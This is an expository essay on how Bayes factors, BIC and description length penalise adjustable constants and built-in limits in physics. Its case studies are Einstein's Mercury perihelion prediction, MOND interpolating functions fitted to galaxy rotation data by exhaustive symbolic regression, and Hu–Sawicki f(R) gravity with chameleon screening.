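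Jefferys and Berger also dropped the assumption of a normal distribution. They found that B is at least about 15 for any prior that is symmetrical about zero and decreases on both sides. The prior that comes closest to this bound is practically flat from −46 to +46 arcseconds. In *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, they describe their approach as an "objective quantification" of the razor.

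The lower bound can fairly be called "objective" if one accepts its conditions. A symmetric prior is reasonable for ε, which could be positive or negative, but less so for Vulcan, because a planet inside Mercury's orbit can only make the perihelion advance. Putting the whole prior on the positive side halves the bound to 7.5. Someone allowed to choose the prior after seeing the data could concentrate it at 41.6, which would make B 0.81, slightly in favor of the adjustable theory.

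The size of the penalty for ε is much less objective, because it depends on what the examiner knew beforehand as well as on the formula. By Norton's figures, a prior of 50 arcseconds a century corresponds to an exponent that is probably within two ten-millionths of 2. Someone who knew less about the planets might have allowed it to differ from 2 by 0.01, and the same calculation would then give a Bayes factor of about a million. Jefferys and Berger's narrow prior is the better choice because it uses information astronomers had, and it also penalizes Newton's law less.

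Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, gets a very different result. He first compared general relativity with Newton's theory plus Vulcan, using a measured advance of 43 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a prior with a standard deviation of 20, which give a Bayes factor of about 400. He then represented the decades of failed searches for Vulcan as an observation of zero with a standard deviation of 5. This narrows the prior's standard deviation to 4.85 and leaves the measured advance almost nine standard deviations away. He reports a Bayes factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷, although his inputs give about 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Nearly all of this comes from the evidence that Vulcan did not exist, so it is a poor measure of the penalty for an adjustable constant. It also relies on the bell curve being accurate nine standard deviations from its centre, which nobody can check.

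Norton is skeptical of such calculations in general and warns of "spurious precision", because they depend on the probability of the evidence if general relativity is false, and nobody knows all the theories that might then be true. He thinks the inference really rests on a rough judgment that another theory would have been very unlikely to give 43 arcseconds. Jefferys and Berger avoid part of this objection by comparing general relativity with one specified rival, so their result that the measurement favors Einstein is sound, though the figure of 28.6 deserves less trust.

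### Counting ε as one constant

Counting parameters gives ε the same penalty whether its range is 50 arcseconds or 5,000. Under AIC the penalty is one nat, which leaves general relativity ahead by 0.8 nats, a factor of 2.2. Under BIC the penalty is zero if the advance counts as a single data point, because ln 1 is zero, so the fitted exponent scores slightly better.

Counting parameters can also miss a difference between two theories that have no adjustable constants. Jefferys and Berger imagine a prankster who may be tossing a fair coin or a two-headed one. After five heads in a row, the Bayes factor for the two-headed coin is 2⁵, or 32.

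Like BIC, though, the Bayes factor leaves out the length of the theory itself. By Desmond's rule, each symbol in Planck's formula added about 2.2 nats. At that rate, two extra symbols would more than cancel general relativity's advantage of 3.4 nats. Norton notes that Einstein's theory replaces Newton's one linear field equation with ten coupled nonlinear ones, although the idea behind them is simple. If an examiner counted every symbol and had only this measurement, Newton's law with ε might well have the shorter total description. Jefferys and Berger leave any such preference to the prior odds.

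### What general relativity takes from Newton

Jefferys and Berger treat general relativity as having no adjustable constant. It does contain one number that physicists obtained from Newton's law. Einstein's field equations say, roughly, that the curvature of spacetime equals a constant κ times the density of energy and momentum. For a weak field that does not change with time they reduce to

∇²Φ = ½κc⁴ρ,

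where Φ is the gravitational potential and ρ the density of matter. Newton's theory has 4πGρ on the right-hand side, so κ must be 8πG/c⁴. Nothing else in general relativity gives this value.

The inverse-square form of Newton's law, however, follows from the field equations. Einstein's 1915 paper, translated in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021), solves these equations for the empty space around the sun. To a first approximation, the quantity that governs slow motion is 1 − α/r, where α is a constant that depends on the sun's mass. A slow planet then accelerates towards the sun at αc²/2r², which equals Newton's GM/r² if α = 2GM/c². Matching the two expressions fixes α, but the exponent is already 2 before the matching. A different value of κ would make gravity stronger or weaker, but it would still follow an inverse-square law.

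Using a limit to fix a constant is a smaller concession than adding a term to pass that limit. The switching function in the invented kinetic-energy formula supplied the whole expression ½mv², whereas general relativity takes only the strength of gravity from Newton's theory, which does not explain that number either. Both theories need G, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the only extra constant is ε in the fitted Newtonian law.

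The ablation test confirms the difference. In Einstein's paper the shape of the orbit follows from

(dx/dφ)² = 2A/B² + (α/B²)x − x² + αx³,

where x is 1/r, φ is the planet's angle around the sun, and A and B are constants of the orbit. Only the last term is absent from Newton's theory. It looks like a suspect term, because deleting it stops the perihelion from advancing and leaves Newton's ellipse. But its coefficient is the same α that sets the strength of the sun's pull, so nobody can adjust it separately. The constant also determines how much the sun bends starlight, which Einstein predicted in the same paper to be 1.7 arcseconds at the sun's edge. For an orbit of given size and shape, doubling α would double the pull, the bending and the advance per revolution.

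Setting ε to zero has a much smaller effect. Mercury's anomaly returns, and the perihelia of the other planets shift a little. According to Norton, Hall's exponent fails because it gives Venus and the earth too large an advance. For the earth it gives about 10 arcseconds a century, against 4 in general relativity. The data Einstein quoted in 1915 were too rough to show this. Astronomers could reliably measure the earth's unexplained advance multiplied by its orbital eccentricity, which was 0.10 ± 0.13. Hall's exponent implies 0.17 and general relativity 0.06.

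The advance per revolution in general relativity is 3πα/(a(1 − e²)), where a is half the long axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity. Einstein then used Kepler's third law to replace α with the orbital period T, which gives

24π³a²/(T²c²(1 − e²)).

General relativity's prediction for Mercury's extra precession requires the speed of light and three measured facts about the orbit, namely its semi-major axis a, period T and eccentricity e. G drops out, although Jefferys and Berger write that the prediction depends only on the constant of gravity and the speed of light. With a = 57.9 million kilometres, T = 87.97 days and e = 0.206, the result is 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 per century.

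A theory can match Newton's law in the Newtonian limit and still give the wrong answer for Mercury. The *Entwurf* (outline) theory, which Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published in 1913, has the Newtonian limit and takes its constant from Newton in the same way as general relativity. But its formula for the advance has 1.25π in place of 3π, so Mercury's perihelion advances by only 18 arcseconds a century. Einstein later explained the difference to his friend Michele Besso. In general relativity, space is curved near the sun even to a first approximation, which affects Mercury's perihelion but does not appear in the Newtonian equations for slow bodies.

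The Newtonian limit did influence which equations Einstein chose. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) describes how in 1912 Einstein considered equations very close to those he published in November 1915, but gave them up partly because he could not see how to get Newton's law from them. He used the limit to select among candidate equations, and mistakenly rejected a good one, but no term of the final theory was added only to pass the limit.

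### Was Einstein aiming at Mercury?

General relativity's agreement with the 43 arcseconds might seem less impressive if Einstein built the theory to produce them. He certainly hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's motion, as he wrote to Conrad Habicht in a December 1907 letter cited by Weinstein. In June 1913 he and Besso calculated the advance for the *Entwurf* theory. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they used a solar mass ten times too large, and the result depends on the square of that mass. Correcting the mistake gives 18 arcseconds.

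Einstein kept the theory, which Janssen and Renn consider reasonable because explaining less than half of the anomaly was disappointing but did not refute it. After giving it up, he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons in a November 1915 letter to Arnold Sommerfeld. Janssen has argued elsewhere that the decisive failure was that the *Entwurf* equations did not hold in a rotating frame of reference. Weinstein replies that Einstein saw the two problems as connected. He had used the same approximation for both, and when he found his error about rotation in September 1915, he suspected that the Mercury result had the same fault.

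Norton puts more weight on how little freedom Einstein had. The requirement that the equations keep their form in all coordinate systems, together with other demands unrelated to planets, had practically fixed the theory, so Einstein would have had nothing to adjust if it had given the wrong advance. The dates support Norton. Einstein presented versions of his equations on 4 and 11 November and the result for Mercury on 18 November. He added a last term on 25 November, but MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* points out that this term makes no difference in empty space, where Mercury moves.

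The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a more general difficulty about evidence that everyone already knows. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a theory T after evidence e is

P(T|e) = P(T)·P(e|T)/P(e).

If the evidence e was known before the theory T existed, then P(e) and P(e|T) are both 1, so e cannot raise the probability of T. Bas van Fraassen replied that physicists learned something new in 1915, namely how the theory bears on the old measurement. Weinstein finds this reasonable but thinks a problem remains. Norton's solution is to calculate as though nobody yet knew the measurement. Jefferys and Berger do the same when they insist on choosing the prior for the adjustable theory without looking at the data.

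Einstein's hopes do not affect the density of 0.16 for general relativity, because the equations fixed the prediction at 42.9 and he could not adjust it. They would matter if he had tried one theory after another until one gave the right result for Mercury. He and Besso calculated the advance for the *Entwurf* theory, and in 1914 Besso calculated it for a rival theory by Gunnar Nordström. Both theories failed. A very unfavorable assumption would be that Einstein picked general relativity as the best of these three on Mercury alone. Dividing the Bayes factor by three, as a crude allowance for that choice, still leaves 9.5 to 1 in favor of general relativity.

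## Galaxy rotation: formulas written to have two limits

The outer stars and gas of spiral galaxies orbit faster than Newton's law of gravity predicts from the visible matter alone. The usual explanation is dark matter. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed instead that Newton's law breaks down at very low accelerations, an idea called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. He specified how gravity behaves far above and far below a certain acceleration, but not in between, so calculating a galaxy's rotation requires a formula that connects the two limits. The connecting formula serves the same purpose as the switching function in the invented kinetic-energy formula, but here astronomers have thousands of measurements between the limits.

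### Two limits and a free choice between them

Let g_bar be the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible stars and gas, which astronomers call baryons, and let g_obs be the acceleration that the observed orbits imply. MOND requires

g_obs = g_bar, when g_bar is much larger than g₀

g_obs = √(g_bar·g₀), when g_bar is much smaller than g₀,

where g₀ is a new constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². The first line is the Newtonian limit, an established result that the theory has to recover, for instance in the solar system. The second is the deep-MOND limit, which is the theory's new claim.

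The deep-MOND limit explains why orbital speeds stay constant far from a galaxy's centre. At a large distance r from a visible mass M, g_bar is GM/r², and a star on a circular orbit at speed v has acceleration v²/r. Setting v²/r equal to √(GMg₀)/r cancels the distance and gives v⁴ = GMg₀. *Dark Matter and MOND successes and degeneracies in reproducing SPARC rotation curves* (2026) points out that this relation between speed and mass determines g₀, and that a plot of g_obs against g_bar bends at the same value. Milgrom already knew about the constant speeds and made his theory fit them. However, astronomers established the plotted relation, called the radial acceleration relation, only in 2016, and *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) credits MOND with having predicted it from the start.

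The formula that joins the limits is called an interpolating function. According to Desmond, it can take any form that satisfies both. Three common choices are

Simple: g_obs = g_bar/2 + √(g_bar²/4 + g_bar·g₀)

Standard: g_obs = √(½g_bar² + ½g_bar·√(g_bar² + 4g₀²))

RAR: g_obs = g_bar/(1 − exp(−√(g_bar/g₀))).

The last formula is named after the radial acceleration relation. When g_bar is large, the exponential approaches zero and the formula reduces to g_bar. When g_bar is small, the denominator, 1 − exp(−√(g_bar/g₀)), is approximately √(g_bar/g₀), so the formula reduces to √(g_bar·g₀). Planck's law passes its long-wavelength limit in the same way, by subtracting 1 from an exponential that approaches 1.

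### Scoring every short formula

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, asked whether the data would lead to MOND's limits if those limits were not assumed beforehand. They used SPARC, which has measured rotation speeds and infrared brightness for 175 galaxies. They removed galaxies with poor-quality data or unsuitable inclination, and points with a velocity uncertainty above 10 per cent, which left 2,696 points from 147 galaxies.

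Their method is Exhaustive Symbolic Regression (ESR), which Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira describe in detail in their 2022 paper of the same name. The program represents a formula as a tree in which every operator, variable and constant is a node. It lists all the trees with a given number of nodes, fills them with permitted symbols in every valid way, merges formulas that are algebraically the same, and fits the constants. For the galaxies, the permitted operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, squares, reciprocals and exponentials. These operations gave about 22 million formulas with at most nine nodes.

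Most symbolic regression programs search selectively and can miss the best formula. In a benchmark that Desmond reports, four of five such programs failed to recover the bell curve that generated 100,000 noise-free points. An exhaustive search will find any formula within its search limits if it fits the constants correctly.

ESR ranks the formulas by description length, or codelength:

L(D) = −ln L̂ + k ln n − (p/2) ln 3 + Σ(½ ln Iᵢᵢ + ln|θᵢ|) + Σ ln cⱼ.

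The term −ln L̂ is the misfit, as in the two-part code. The next term, k ln n, is the length of the formula without its constants. A formula with k nodes and n kinds of symbol is one of nᵏ possible sequences, so specifying it takes ln(nᵏ) = k ln n nats.

As a check, the RAR function can be written as x/(1 − exp(√x/θ)), where x is g_bar and θ is a negative constant. This expression has nine nodes: two division signs, two x's, a minus sign, an exponential, a square root and the constants 1 and θ. ESR treats all constants as one kind of symbol, so there are six kinds. The result is 9 ln 6 = 16.1 nats, which matches the published figure.

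The terms containing θᵢ and Iᵢᵢ measure the length of the p fitted constants. Stating a constant θ to the nearest Δ takes ln(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus ln 2 for its sign. A larger Δ shortens this, but rounding moves the constant away from its best value and adds IΔ²/24 nats of misfit on average, where the Fisher information I measures how sharply the misfit rises on either side of the best value. The sum is smallest when Δ = √(12/I), which gives ½ ln I + ln|θ| − ½ ln 3 for each constant, plus half a nat for the average rounding error. The published formula omits this half nat. A formula with nine nodes has at most four constants, so the omission lowers the total by at most 2 nats. For the RAR function, the constant g₀ takes 3.9 nats, enough to state its fitted value of 1.13 (in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s²) to the nearest 0.05.

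The last term, Σ ln cⱼ, covers whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2x.

### Formulas that beat the ones physicists wrote

The table gives the results in nats. The totals are negative because the likelihood of a continuous measurement is a density, which can exceed 1. Changing the measurement units shifts all the totals equally, so only their differences matter.

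| Formula | Nodes | Misfit | Symbols | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found by ESR | 9 | −1279.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | −1250.6 |
| RAR with its 1 set free | 9 | −1250.9 | 17.5 | 7.3 | −1226.1 |
| Double power law | 11 | −1252.3 | 17.7 | 18.5 | −1216.1 |
| Simple | 10 | −1217.3 | 18.6 | 3.9 | −1194.8 |
| RAR | 9 | −1212.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 | −1192.7 |
| Simple with external field | 59 | −1238.9 | 139.9 | 5.6 | −1093.4 |
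| Standard | 14 | −939.5 | 27.9 | 4.1 | −907.5 |

The best formula is 55.8 nats shorter than the Simple function. Its three constants take about 10 nats more than the single constant of the Simple function, but it fits better by 61.8 nats. BIC also prefers it, by 108 points. With x for g_bar in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², the formula is

g_obs = 0.84(|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x).

This formula is implausible as a law of gravity because its first term vanishes at x = 0.02, where the predicted acceleration drops to about a tenth of its value on either side. The drop is within the range of the data, which starts at x = 0.0083. The top six formulas all have a kink near this point. Desmond and colleagues found no feature in the data to explain it, and suspect that a kink is the simplest way for a nine-node formula to change direction quickly. They kept these formulas because they saw no principled reason to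 exclude them.

To check whether the ten best formulas agree with MOND, they calculated how each behaves far beyond the data. At either end g_obs usually becomes proportional to a power of g_bar, and in MOND that power (the slope) is 1 at high acceleration and ½ at low acceleration. None of the ten formulas has both limits. Six have a slope of 1 at high acceleration, but only four of those also have the coefficient of 1 that the Newtonian limit requires. The other two, ranked first and eighth, have coefficients of 0.84 and 0.72. At low acceleration only the sixth-ranked formula has a slope of exactly ½. Three others have slopes between 0.52 and 0.54, and the remaining six level off at a constant acceleration.

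If one accepts the preference for short formulas as a prior, a formula with description length L(D) has relative probability exp(−L(D)). Desmond added up these probabilities and found a probability close to 1 that g_obs levels off at low acceleration.

That would be strong evidence against MOND if the calculation were reliable. One reason to doubt it is that it treats the 2,696 points as independent. Points from the same galaxy share its distance, its inclination and the assumed ratio of stellar mass to light, so an error in any of these moves them together, as Desmond and colleagues acknowledge. The data therefore contain less information than the calculation assumes, and a formula can gain many nats by fitting the errors in a few galaxies.

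### The same search on data that MOND generated

Desmond and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data generated from a known function. They kept the accelerations g_bar and the error sizes of the SPARC points, calculated g_obs from the RAR function with g₀ = 1.127, and added random errors. They made ten such sets to reduce the effect of chance and ran the same search on all ten together.

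Fifteen formulas had a shorter description than the function that had generated the data. The best was

g_obs = 0.0091 + 0.63x + √x,

which beat the RAR function by 6.3 nats. The following comparison, calculated from the two formulas, shows why the search could not tell them apart.

| g_bar (10⁻¹⁰ m/s²) | RAR function | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (below the data) | 0.0107 | 0.0192 |
| 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
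| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| 1 | 1.639 | 1.639 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 65 (top of the data) | 65 | 49 |

The formulas agree to three digits in the middle of the measured range of accelerations, where they are easiest to test, and differ by a few per cent near the low end. At the high end they differ by a quarter, but the assumed uncertainty in stellar masses is also 25 per cent there. Outside the measured range they no longer agree. The best formula tends to 0.63 g_bar at high acceleration and to a constant at low acceleration, so it has neither of the two limits.

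Of the ten best formulas for the artificial data, only the sixth has both of MOND's limits. A coefficient close to 0.64 kept appearing in place of 1, and Desmond and colleagues could not explain why. Expanding the RAR function for small x offers a partial explanation. The expansion begins √(g₀x) + x/2, so the coefficient of x starts at ½ and approaches 1 only at high acceleration. A formula with a single fixed coefficient has to use a value between the two.

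More points of the same kind would not put the right function first, because some of the simpler formulas also fit slightly better. The search needs data with a wider range of accelerations or smaller errors. Desmond and colleagues conclude that the SPARC relation can neither confirm nor refute MOND, and the test supports that conclusion. In the same test, an examiner who ranked formulas by description length to detect inserted limits would have rejected the correct limits, even though they were true of the data.

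The artificial data were much easier to describe than the real ones. The formula with the shortest description had a misfit of −2045 nats on the artificial data, against −1279 for the corresponding formula on the galaxy data. Either real galaxies do not follow a single curve as closely as MOND requires, or the simulated errors were too simple. The study's results do not show which.

### The number 1 in the RAR function

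In the version of ESR used for the galaxies, every constant in a formula is free, so the search never produced the RAR function itself. The closest formula it generated was

g_obs = x/(exp(θ₀) − |θ₁|^√x),

in which exp(θ₀) takes the place of the 1. It came seventeenth. The fitted θ₀ is 0.03, so the 1 becomes 1.03.

Changing the 1 in the denominator to 1.03 removes the deep-MOND limit. As x approaches zero, |θ₁|^√x approaches 1, so the original denominator shrinks in proportion to √x and g_obs becomes proportional to the square root of g_bar. The changed denominator levels off at about 0.03, so g_obs becomes roughly 30 times g_bar and the log-log slope is 1 instead of ½. This change in slope takes effect at accelerations several times weaker than any in the data. At high acceleration, the changed formula gives 0.97 g_bar, so it also loses the exact Newtonian limit.

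Planck's law behaves in the same way, since any number other than 1 in its denominator gives the wrong long-wavelength limit. Once Planck had derived the 1, nobody had a reason to treat it as a free parameter. The 1 in the RAR function has no such derivation, and 1.03 fits the galaxy data better. Making the constant a free parameter improves the fit by 38.1 nats and adds 4.8 nats to the function's description, for a net gain of 33.3 nats.

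On the artificial data, the formula with an exact 1 correctly had a shorter description than the one with the fitted value, 0.995. Fitting the constant improved the fit by only 1 nat and added 3.2 nats of complexity. The fitted version would also have failed outside the range of the data, because its denominator reaches zero at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ m/s², where the predicted acceleration becomes infinite. Desmond plans a new version of ESR that replaces fitted constants with whole numbers, fractions or known constants wherever this shortens the description. It would restore the 1 on the artificial data, but on the SPARC data the fit would still favor 1.03.

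### A predicted effect that costs 121 nats

In Newton's theory, a uniform gravitational field from outside a galaxy accelerates all its stars equally and leaves their motions relative to one another unchanged. MOND is not linear, so the outside field does affect these relative motions. Milgrom described this external field effect in 1983. *The radial acceleration relation at the EDGE of galaxy formation* (2025) explains that a small galaxy orbiting a large one should therefore behave more like a Newtonian system than it would in isolation.

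To include the effect of the outside field, Desmond and colleagues used a formula that Kyu-Hyun Chae and Milgrom had fitted to simulations of one version of MOND. It reduces to the Simple function when the outside field is zero, and adds one constant for the strength of that field, which they assumed to be the same for all galaxies. The formula reduces the misfit by 21.6 nats, but it has 59 nodes, and its symbols take 139.9 nats instead of 18.6, an increase of 121.3. The extra constant adds 1.7 nats, so the total description is 101.4 nats longer, which counts decisively against including the effect.

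The better fit lowers BIC by 2 × 21.6, or 43.2, and the extra constant raises it by ln 2696, or 7.9. The net change of −35 is strong support, by the usual standards, for the formula with the extra constant, but BIC has no penalty for the other 49 nodes.

BIC gives the more sensible answer here. The fitted field strength is close to what astronomers expect from the matter around these galaxies. On the artificial data without an outside field, the fit set the strength to zero, so the constant does not improve the fit to just any data. The 59 nodes are also a poor measure of what MOND has to assume, because they describe an approximate solution for a spinning disk. The effect follows from the theory's field equation without a further term. Counting the solution's length against MOND is like counting the length of a formula for Mercury's orbit against general relativity, in addition to Einstein's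 equations. This argument does not cover every version of MOND, since the effect may be negligible in those that change inertia instead of gravity.

Still, BIC got the answer right without examining the formula.

In a second test on artificial data, description length favored the wrong formula. Desmond and colleagues generated g_obs from the 59-node formula, but √(x² + 2x) − 0.06 had the shortest description length, about 130 nats less than that of the true formula. The Simple function without an outside field was also shorter than the true formula, by 79 nats. Allowing the hyperbolic tangent as a single operator would cut the true formula to 45 nodes, which would still take more than 100 nats at the same rate per node. The SPARC data would need almost six times as many points for the gain in fit to offset the extra symbols and the extra constant.

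The freed RAR function may be a simple substitute for the external field. MOND with an external field also predicts a slope of 1 at the lowest accelerations, because the galaxy becomes Newtonian again with stronger effective gravity. On the artificial data with an external field, the freed function fitted best with θ₀ = 0.03 and θ₁ = 0.44, the same values as for the real galaxies. The figure of 1.03 may therefore come from the external field effect, although errors shared within galaxies could also have produced it. If it does come from the external field, the loss of the deep-MOND limit is consistent with MOND, which predicts that loss for galaxies that are not isolated.

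### Limits fixed by the form and limits fixed by the fit

Desmond and colleagues distinguish limits that a formula has for any values of its constants from limits that depend on the constants' fitted values. The table compares the RAR function with three of the ten best formulas for the SPARC data.

| Formula | Slope at low acceleration | Slope at high acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| RAR function | ½ for any g₀ | 1 for any g₀ |
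| Sixth: √x·exp(½·\|θ₀ + x\|^θ₁) | ½ for any constants | ½ if θ₁ is zero or negative, otherwise infinite |
| Seventh: (\|θ₀\|ˣ/x)^θ₁ + x | −θ₁, fitted as 0.52 | 1 for the fitted constants, infinite for some others |
| Eighth: √\|θ₀ + x\| + θ₁x | 0, unless θ₀ is exactly zero | 1 |

A limit fixed by a formula's form rather than by the fit may still not be structural, because the form may come from a derivation or may have been selected because it has that limit. The RAR function passes both limits for every g₀ because it was chosen to do so. The kinetic-energy switch also gives Newton's law for every v₀, which was its only purpose. The sixth formula has its ½ because a program that tries every short formula will try some that begin with √x.

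A good fit at ordinary accelerations also doesn't support a limit fixed by the function's form, because the function has that limit for every value of g₀. The double power law can disagree with the theoretical limits because it fits its two slopes separately, and on the SPARC data they are 0.60 and 1.03. These are close to what MOND with an external field would produce, although neither matches its theoretical limit and 0.60 alone looks like evidence against MOND. The same fit to artificial data gives 0.54 and 0.90 when the RAR function generated the data, and 0.60 and 0.98 when the data include an external field.

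Ablation does not settle whether the interpolating function is an inserted term. Replacing one function with another leaves both limits intact but changes the predictions between them, and galaxies test those predictions. The Standard function, for example, is 287 nats worse than the Simple one. The choice of function also matters in the Solar System. *On the tension between the Radial Acceleration Relation and Solar System quadrupole* (2024) discusses the Cassini spacecraft's measurements at Saturn between 2004 and 2013, which show no sign of a distortion in the sun's field that MOND leads one to expect. The paper cites a 2016 finding that many functions that describe galaxies well are inconsistent with this result.

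So something else does fail, which answers the second ablation question and, by the rule used for the kinetic-energy formula, counts in favor of the interpolating function. Yet physicists undoubtedly chose the function by hand, to fit the data between the limits as well as at them. A term that does both passes the ablation test even if nobody has derived either fit.

### Newer measurements

The relation has held up well. *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (2026) fitted it to 2,803 points from all 175 SPARC galaxies, including those that earlier studies had removed. The scatter is 0.144 dex, a factor of about 1.4, which is no more than measurement errors would cause. The paper also finds that a standard dark-matter halo can reproduce the relation only if its concentration is adjusted separately for each galaxy, and the adjustments conflict with the expected link between concentration and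 mass. Counting constants therefore strongly favors MOND, which needs one for all the galaxies, while the halo model needs at least one for each.

Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, have since recovered part of the relation with a program that was not told what to look for. They gave it the contributions of gas and stars separately, for 48 galaxies with especially regular motions. The program found that g_obs depends on a single weighted sum of the two, which is the acceleration g_bar. It did not find a unique formula for the dependence, which agrees with the earlier result from artificial data. The evidence that one variable controls the rotation is good, but the evidence for how the formula joins its two limits is much weaker.

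Some researchers dispute that one curve fits all galaxies. *The Rotation Curve of the Milky Way* (2026) cites 2019 work in which dwarf and faint disk galaxies depart systematically from the curve. *MIGHTEE-HI* (2025) added mostly low-mass, gas-rich galaxies and found that fitting these alone gives a different g₀ from fitting the combined sample.

Measurements at the lowest accelerations have already led astronomers to change the curve once. In 2017 the only measurements in this range came from dwarf satellite galaxies, where g_obs seemed to level off. According to *A correlation predicting galaxies without dark matter* (2026), Federico Lelli and colleagues therefore fitted the relation with a curve that took these dwarfs into account. Astronomers later measured the same range around giant galaxies, using the way the galaxies' gravity bends light from objects behind them. Desmond and colleagues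 interpreted the first of these measurements as indicating a slope of about ½, with no levelling off.

These measurements can distinguish between formulas that rotation curves cannot. At a g_bar of 10⁻¹⁴ m/s², the RAR function gives a g_obs of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² m/s², and ESR's best formula for the SPARC data gives about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, about 18 times as much. If the slope of ½ holds that far down, ESR's formula, which won by 55.8 nats, is too high by more than a factor of ten at this acceleration, which is about 80 times weaker than the weakest in the SPARC data.

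## Modified gravity designed to agree with general relativity in the solar system

Astronomers chose MOND's interpolating functions to join two limits that the theory already had. Hu and Sawicki (2007), in *Models of f(R) Cosmic Acceleration that Evade Solar-System Tests*, started from a list of limits and looked for a function that would pass them. They state this openly, but it is less clear how much they had to insert, because part of the theory's agreement with general relativity near the sun follows from its field equations.

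### Four requirements and one function

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. Standard cosmology accounts for this by adding a cosmological constant Λ to general relativity, but some physicists would rather change the law of gravity. Einstein's equations follow from a quantity called the action, whose gravitational part is the Ricci scalar R, a number that measures the curvature of spacetime at each point. An f(R) theory replaces R with R + f(R). This gives general relativity with a cosmological constant if f is the constant −2Λ, and generally a new theory if f varies with R.

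Hu and Sawicki wanted an f(R) theory that meets four requirements:

1. In the early universe it should behave like standard cosmology, which the cosmic microwave background has tested well there.
2. At late times the expansion should accelerate almost as in standard cosmology, but without a true cosmological constant.
3. It should have enough adjustable freedom to cover as wide a range of late-time behaviour as observations allow.
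4. It should include the behaviour of standard cosmology as a limiting case.

They concluded that f should be zero at zero curvature and tend to a constant at high curvature, and chose

f(R) = −m²·c₁(R/m²)ⁿ/(c₂(R/m²)ⁿ + 1),

where m² is a curvature set by the average density of matter today, and c₁, c₂ and n are positive numbers. When R is much larger than m², the 1 in the denominator is negligible, the powers of R cancel, and f approaches −m²c₁/c₂. The theory then imitates a cosmological constant.

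The formula contains a switching function. Writing 2Λ for m²c₁/c₂ and R_c for m²/c₂^(1/n) turns it into

f(R) = −2Λ(1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + (R/R_c)ⁿ).

This s is the switch from the invented kinetic-energy formula, with curvature in place of speed and n in place of 4.

### What is left to measure

Matching standard cosmology fixes most of the constants. The density of matter fixes m. The ratio c₁/c₂ has to equal 6Ω_Λ/Ω_m, where Ω_Λ and Ω_m are the shares of dark energy and matter in the universe's total energy. With Hu and Sawicki's values of 0.76 and 0.24, the ratio is 19. That leaves n and c₂. *Cosmological constraints on viable f(R) models using weak lensing* (2026) gives the formula for replacing c₂ with f_R0, which is the derivative f_R = df/dR at today's average curvature. Many researchers also set n = 1. As *Toward testing gravity with LSST using E_G* (2025) points out, f_R0 alone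 then determines how far the theory departs from general relativity. It is negative, so researchers usually quote its size, |f_R0|. At high curvature the function becomes

f(R) ≈ −2Λ + |f_R0|R₀²/R,

where R₀ is today's average curvature, about 41m².

With n = 1, the theory has one more constant than standard cosmology, so AIC adds a penalty of 2. The function simplifies to −2Λ·R/(R + R_c), which has six more symbols than −2Λ. By Desmond's rule, these add 6 ln 6, or 10.8 nats, not counting the nats needed to specify the value of R_c. Since standard cosmology is shorter and fits current data equally well, the theory scores worse on both measures.

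An ablation test would replace Hu and Sawicki's function f with its high-curvature approximation. Practically every prediction would stay the same, but the theory would then contain a cosmological constant. Hu and Sawicki can say that their theory has none only because f is zero at zero curvature, and no observation can test f there. The average curvature of the universe is still falling, but it will level off near 38m². For |f_R0| = 10⁻⁶, f changes from its low-curvature to its high-curvature form at a curvature about 460,000 times lower than today's. Hu and Sawicki note that the shape of f below about 40m² has no effect on the theory's observable behaviour when |f_R0| is small.

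### How the extra force becomes short-ranged

In general relativity the curvature follows the local density of matter ρ. Apart from a small contribution from Λ, R equals 8πGρ in units where the speed of light is 1. In an f(R) theory with small f_R, the curvature instead obeys

∇²f_R = (R − 8πGρ)/3.

This makes f_R a separate field that spreads out from matter and exerts a force. Wherever R stays far below 8πGρ, this extra force is a third as strong as ordinary gravity for any function f.

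Measurements in the solar system would have detected such a force long ago unless something suppressed it. Khoury and Weltman had already proposed a way to suppress it in *Chameleon Fields*. In their chameleon mechanism, the range of a force depends on the density of the surrounding matter, so the force can act over long distances in nearly empty space but only over very short distances on Earth.

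In an f(R) theory, the range is approximately √(3f″), where f″ is the second derivative of f at the local curvature. For Hu and Sawicki's function with n = 1, f″ is 2|f_R0|R₀²/R³. If R is proportional to the density, a hundredfold increase in density shortens the range a thousandfold. The table gives the range for |f_R0| = 10⁻⁶, calculated from Hu and Sawicki's formulas.

| Place | Density of matter (g/cm³) | Range of the extra force |
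|---|---|---|
| Average over the universe | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10 million light-years |
| Milky Way near the sun | 10⁻²⁴ | 2 light-years |
| Base of the sun's corona | 10⁻¹⁵ | 600 metres |

A range of two light-years is still much longer than the solar system, so the short range inside the sun has to do the rest. The force from matter deep in the sun dies out before it reaches the surface, and only a thin outer layer contributes to the force outside. Hu and Sawicki express the effect through γ, which compares how strongly a mass curves space with how strongly it attracts slow bodies. General relativity has γ = 1. If M is the sun's mass and M_eff the mass of the contributing layer,

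γ − 1 = −2M_eff/(3M + M_eff).

If the whole sun contributes, γ is ½. Measurements with the Cassini spacecraft showed that γ differs from 1 by less than 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the layer can contain at most about 1/29,000 of the sun's mass.

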